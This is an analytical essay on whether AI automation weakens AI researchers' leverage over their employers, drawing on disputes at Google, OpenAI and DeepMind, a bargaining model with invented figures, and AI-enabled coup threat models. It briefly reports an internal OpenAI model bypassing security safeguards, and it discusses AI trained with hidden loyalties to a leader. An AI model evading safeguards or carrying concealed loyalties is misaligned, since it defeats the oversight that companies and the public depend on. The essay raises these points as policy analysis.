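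Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the argument, because each side could explain away the other's evidence. When a model failed at a task as simple as using a mouse, one side saw a lack of general intelligence and the other saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. Likewise, fast progress on coding might mean that all other tasks will follow, or only that coding is unusually easy to specify and score.

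The evidence since the workshop has moved somewhat towards the faster view. METR's time horizons are doubling more quickly, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop a further acceleration. The human advantage in research taste also looks less secure, since models can now choose experiments better than human experts on well-defined problems. The best recent evidence for the slower view is the models' failure to design useful evaluations. It suggests that humans may quickly lose their advantage in predicting which experiment will raise a known score, but keep it for longer in deciding which score is worth raising.

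Computing power is a different kind of limit, because a company can't remove it by training a better AI researcher. Ten thousand agents with good ideas still have to share the same chips. A company can ease the limit by choosing its experiments better and by using more efficient training methods. But some methods may work only in very large models, as several have, and finding out eventually requires paying for a large run. A company with excellent AI researchers might therefore have a long queue of promising experiments, and whoever decided their order would have considerable influence over the research.

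### Who does the work now

Companies divide the work differently, and people still review much of what AI produces. This table is a rough picture for late 2026.

| Work | Mostly done by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | AI, with human review | Company figures; Kinniment and colleagues |
| Improving a program against a clear score | AI | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Filtering training data and grading answers | AI | Toner and colleagues |
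| Making practice tasks for new models | People and AI | Toner and colleagues |
| Designing experiments and interpreting results | People and AI | Chan and colleagues |
| Designing new evaluations | People | Newsroom America |
| Setting research directions | People | METR's 2026 assessment of four companies |

The shared work is changing fastest. Researchers used to write an experiment's code, run it and examine the results. Now an agent can do most of this, and the researcher checks whether it tested the right thing. Each experiment takes less of the researcher's time, but a researcher who writes little code may gradually lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot a mistake. Chan and colleagues list this loss among the ways automation could weaken human oversight. The weapons laboratories had a similar worry about their young designers.

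The tasks in the last two rows may stay with people for different reasons. Models are still poor at designing evaluations, while setting research directions is partly a matter of authority, because it determines which teams get computing power and what the company will sell.

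## Are AI researchers losing bargaining power?

AI agents now write much of the leading companies' code, and they can choose experiments better than people on well-defined problems. If bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, researchers should be winning less from their employers than before. Disputes since 2018 fit that prediction only loosely. Few of the people involved stopped working, so the companies were mostly responding to threats, resignations and bad publicity.

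### The threat to leave OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees said in a signed letter that they might follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs for all the employees. Within two days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

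This is the clearest win for AI staff so far, and they only had to threaten to leave. The board's loss in the earlier formula, *D*, would have been enormous because nearly everyone would have left at once. Microsoft's offer also made *E*, the staff's own loss from leaving, very small. But the employees were on the same side as their chief executive and the company's biggest investor, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that depended on the company surviving. Their win over four directors therefore doesn't show that they could have defeated Altman.

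### Protests over military work

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Managers resisted at first, but eventually chose not to renew the contract (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, so the concession lasted less than seven years.

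A bigger dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse as well. Nearly 900 people signed the letter (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes a similar request from unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

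All these companies agreed to the Pentagon's terms or something close to them. At OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, left over the issue, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The staff may have helped to win this concession, but the customers may have too.

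Google's deal followed in April. About a thousand employees signed a letter against it, but the company told them it "proudly" worked with the military. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said staff now have less influence because layoffs have made them less secure and companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise in 2018.

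Only one of those reasons is about AI replacing people. Giving in to employees had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop one project, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon told the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. So Google might have rejected its employees' demand even if they had been as hard to replace as before.

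Staff at Google DeepMind in London then tried to unionise. Their demands included an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The campaign also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Nobody seems to have reported one taking place.

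Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to negotiate through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes Google's reply that it had "acted in good faith from the outset". By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. Even if the unions win, they may not get what they want, because Google argues that they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

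One engineer, Sofia Liguori, did stop working. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she used sick leave and holiday to stay off work, starting the day after Google announced the deal, and resigned in October. She had joined to work on AI for electricity grids, so her absence probably did little to delay the military work. The contract is still in place, although other DeepMind staff have resigned, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

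After leaving DeepMind, Liguori published her employment contract, which barred staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is now looking to amend that clause for existing staff. Liguori no longer had any work to withhold, so her influence must have come from publicity.

### A letter that the bosses signed

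On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The published statement had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 a few days later.

The signatories did not threaten to withhold work, and Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask their own employers to slow down. Many of those employers agreed with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

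In September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only big companies could afford.

The companies have also slowed some of their own work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model bypassed its security safeguards.

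It is unclear how much researchers influenced these delays. VandeHei and Allen say that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company in that position might well slow down to keep its staff. But OpenAI was also responding to a security incident, and Anthropic's leaders had wanted a slowdown for months. It is hard to infer who has more power from an outcome that both staff and managers wanted.

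| Dispute | Demand | Was work withheld? | Employer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Drop Project Maven | Several people resigned | Resisted, then gave way | Contract not renewed, and a promise that lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | No, but nearly everyone threatened to leave | Board negotiated | Altman returned within days |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | At least one resignation | Both signed deals | OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts |
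| Google DeepMind, 2026 | End military use and allow moral refusal | One engineer stayed away, and several people resigned | Declined recognition, offered talks | Contract stands, ballot pending |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI | No | Several leaders signed | Voluntary accord, no new laws |

Staff do seem to have become less able to win concessions from their managers since 2018. But there are only a few cases, and staff demands became more expensive to meet at about the same time as AI improved.

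### What a pay offer measures

Researchers' pay seems to be evidence against a loss of bargaining power. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta reportedly offered another researcher, the 24-year-old Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Companies seldom confirm such figures, and the offers went to very few people, but they suggest that Meta thought a few individuals were extremely hard to replace. Meta may also have been paying partly to keep them away from rivals, or for what they knew about another company's failed experiments.

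A researcher can be worth a great deal to a company and still have almost no say over what it does. Suppose losing her would cost the company 70, in the invented units of the earlier tables, and dropping a military contract would cost it 500. She might get a rise of 40, but if she demands that the company drop the contract, it will do better to let her leave. If eight researchers like her threatened to leave together, the company would stand to lose 560, assuming the losses add up, and would have a reason to drop the contract.

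High pay can make joint action harder. Someone who will lose $50 million in shares by resigning has a large *E*, and a company can offer more money to the few people whose departure would hurt it most. Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it hasn't laid anyone off for years, but the company still hasn't given its staff a say over military contracts.

### Three views of where leverage is going

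The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise soon, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. Their best argument is that employees can use their current leverage to win lasting protections, such as a contractual right to refuse work. A researcher who waits three years may have to ask for the same right when agents can do most of her job. Catalini and colleagues' Codifier's Curse gives a reason to expect this, since experts who check AI's work also produce the examples that train it.

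Other tech workers seem to have similar worries. In July 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is several times as many as signed the Pentagon letter, though the petition covered many kinds of work besides AI research. But union organisers always have a reason to urge workers to join now, and Steinhorn's publisher is sympathetic to them. Their prediction could come true for ordinary engineers long before it does for the people who decide what to train.

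The case for lasting leverage depends on the people who choose which ideas get a large share of the company's chips. If agents can test a thousand ideas a week, that choice becomes more valuable, because one bad decision could waste months of computing time. Timothy B. Lee comes closest to this view, although he was writing about AI's abilities, not bargaining. Meta's pay offers also support it, and companies' apparent reluctance to let agents set research agendas may as well.

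But even if this is right, it may protect only a few dozen people at each company. They would often be senior enough to be part of management, and some of the most prominent are founders. The chief scientist's irreplaceable judgment doesn't help a junior researcher who objects to a contract unless the chief scientist objects too.

Another view is that skill was never the main source of researchers' influence. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan, "I don't think that leverage has ever been very direct." In this researcher's account, staff won by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union likewise emphasizes collective rights. Liguori won a concession after giving up her job, and most signers of the Maven petition could not have been among the world's few best AI researchers. The atomic scientists of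 1945 were also most effective when they were famous and could speak openly.

This view explains the political disputes better than the other two, but skill still matters. Journalists listen to AI researchers partly because the researchers understand the technology and see it before anyone else does. Liguori herself told Steinhorn that models need continuous work and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". If she is right, a strike by researchers would be far more powerful than a petition. Nobody has tried one, so the companies may not know any better than the researchers how much harm it would do.

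### When the staff leave and the agents stay

The formula shows what would have to change for Liguori's claim to become false. As before, *v* is the monthly value of the work, *s* the share that continues, *T* the months until replacements are fully productive, and *c* the cost of finding and training them. All the numbers are invented. The lone researcher has a negative *E* because a rival would pay her more.

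| Who threatens to leave | v | s | T | c | D | E | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, before agents | 100 | 0.95 | 12 | 10 | 70 | −10 | 40 |
| One researcher, with agents | 100 | 0.98 | 4 | 10 | 18 | −10 | 14 |
| One researcher, with agents, more valuable work | 400 | 0.98 | 4 | 10 | 42 | −10 | 26 |
| All researchers, before agents | 100 | 0.1 | 36 | 500 | 3,740 | 200 | 1,770 |
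| All researchers, with agents | 100 | 0.6 | 12 | 500 | 980 | 200 | 390 |
| All researchers, with agents, more valuable work | 400 | 0.6 | 12 | 500 | 2,420 | 200 | 1,110 |

With agents, the concession the lone researcher can win falls from 40 to 14. If agents also make the laboratory's work four times as valuable, she can win 26. The work would have to become seven and a half times as valuable for her to win 40 again.

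The bigger change is that AI agents could weaken the staff's collective bargaining power, which documents and trained successors had mostly not reduced. If every researcher left, the agents could still write programs and run experiments, which a weapons laboratory's files and codes could not do.

The answer depends heavily on how well agents would work without experienced people to direct them. The table assumes that 60 per cent of the work would continue. If only 20 per cent continued and rebuilding the staff took 30 months, the researchers could still win 1,350 with the work at its original value. Companies could test this by leaving agents to run a project alone for a few months, though they would have little reason to publish a poor result.

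### If AI does the junior work

Automation could also make experienced researchers harder to replace for a while. People usually learn research by doing small jobs for someone more skilled, such as cleaning data or rerunning an experiment. If AI agents do those jobs, a company may hire fewer beginners or teach them less, and then have fewer people ready to take over when a senior researcher leaves.

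Ide first set out a model of this process in July 2025. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice who works for an expert acquires that expert's skill. Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings, and they can't borrow against skills that a lender can't repossess. They can pay only by working for low wages, and automation makes that work less useful to the expert.

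Suppose the best expert has a skill of 10 and employs four novices, who will all reach 10. Machines then take over half the routine work, so the expert needs only two novices. The other two go to work for an expert with a skill of 5, who could not previously afford to hire. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine work better and a second expert is now producing. But two of the novices will now reach only 5, so the next generation's average skill is 7.5 instead of 10, even though nobody lost a job. Ide finds that growth can slow for this reason, and that people can be worse off overall when later generations are counted.

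However, if automation saves the best expert so much time that she can run twice as many projects, she may still employ all four novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the gloomier case better, but direct evidence on who now learns from whom is scarce. The model assumes that people learn tacit skills only by working beside an expert. A company that can train an AI model on the expert's decisions has another way to keep some of those skills.

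Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, looked at experienced and junior developers together. They asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do that they could not do before, and analysed 331 answers. About 45 per cent described familiar work done faster, 37 per cent described work that had been out of reach, and 12 per cent described new work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them.

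The developers surveyed were learning new skills from AI, which is some evidence against the worry about training. But Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey can't show how many already have, because it covered only new abilities at a single point in time, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied.

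If hollow orchestrators became common, a researcher who could still spot a subtle mistake would be worth more. In the example with agents, a shortage of successors that doubled *T* from four months to eight would raise her concession from 14 to 18, still well below 40. Choudhuri and colleagues also found developers writing down their tacit knowledge to guide AI's work, so the people who keep their judgment may be helping to make it less scarce.

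The gain would probably not last long anyway. When the weapons laboratories stopped hiring in the 1990s, most of their designers were over 50. Many AI researchers are in their twenties and thirties, so unless people leave early, their employers won't need a new generation for decades, and may not need one even then.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A loss of leverage among researchers would matter to other people too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old check on leaders. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. If AI systems can do that work, the leader needs far fewer people to cooperate.

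The same argument applies inside an AI company. If its head wanted to build a model with a hidden loyalty to himself, today he would probably need several skilled researchers to do the work and keep quiet. If AI agents did the work, he might need only one or two other people. Later models could inherit the loyalty, and fewer people would be around to notice.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend, among other things, that developers train AI systems to refuse such orders. This could be a stronger check than human refusal, because every copy of a model could refuse. But whoever controls the training can remove this behavior, so someone else would need to be able to inspect the training. Amodei's proposals for independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies would help with that, and they would not depend on employees being hard to replace.

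A more sceptical reply is that experts were never a very reliable check, so losing it matters less. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb although Bethe and Feynman would not work on it. Hymans found that mistreating scientists could slow a bomb programme, but the scientists seldom gained from the delay. Even so, one refusal at the right moment could still matter enormously.

Employees can also use their leverage to remove a check on their company's leader. OpenAI's directors were formally responsible for overseeing Altman when they fired him in 2023. Whether or not that was a good decision, the company's employees had more power than the board and used it to bring him back and force most of the directors out.

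Staff are also witnesses, and they may be harder to replace as witnesses than as workers. Liguori could tell outsiders about her contract even though DeepMind could run without her. A leader who needs only three people has three possible whistleblowers, and can choose them for their loyalty.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Only the government paid American weapons designers. An AI researcher can often move to a rival within weeks, which makes threats to leave far more believable and helps explain the pay offers. But competition also makes it harder for researchers to stop a kind of work. Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Oppenheimer's colleagues had no American rival that could take over their work in 1944, so a joint refusal would have stopped the American bomb.

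AI is also moving much faster. Weapons designers took five or ten years to train, and their leverage changed over decades. New AI staff may be almost impossible to train, according to one argument in Steinhorn's article, because the technology changes before they have settled in. That would favour the people already there, as long as their own knowledge doesn't go out of date as quickly. But the pace puts slow institutions at a disadvantage. DeepMind's staff asked for union recognition in May and were still waiting in December. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that agents can complete would have roughly quadrupled in that time.

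The largest difference is that a company can copy an AI agent. When the American government wanted a second group of designers, it had to recruit people, who had interests of their own. A company that has trained one agent able to do a researcher's job can run thousands of copies if it has enough chips, and none of them will take a job with a rival or vote for a union.
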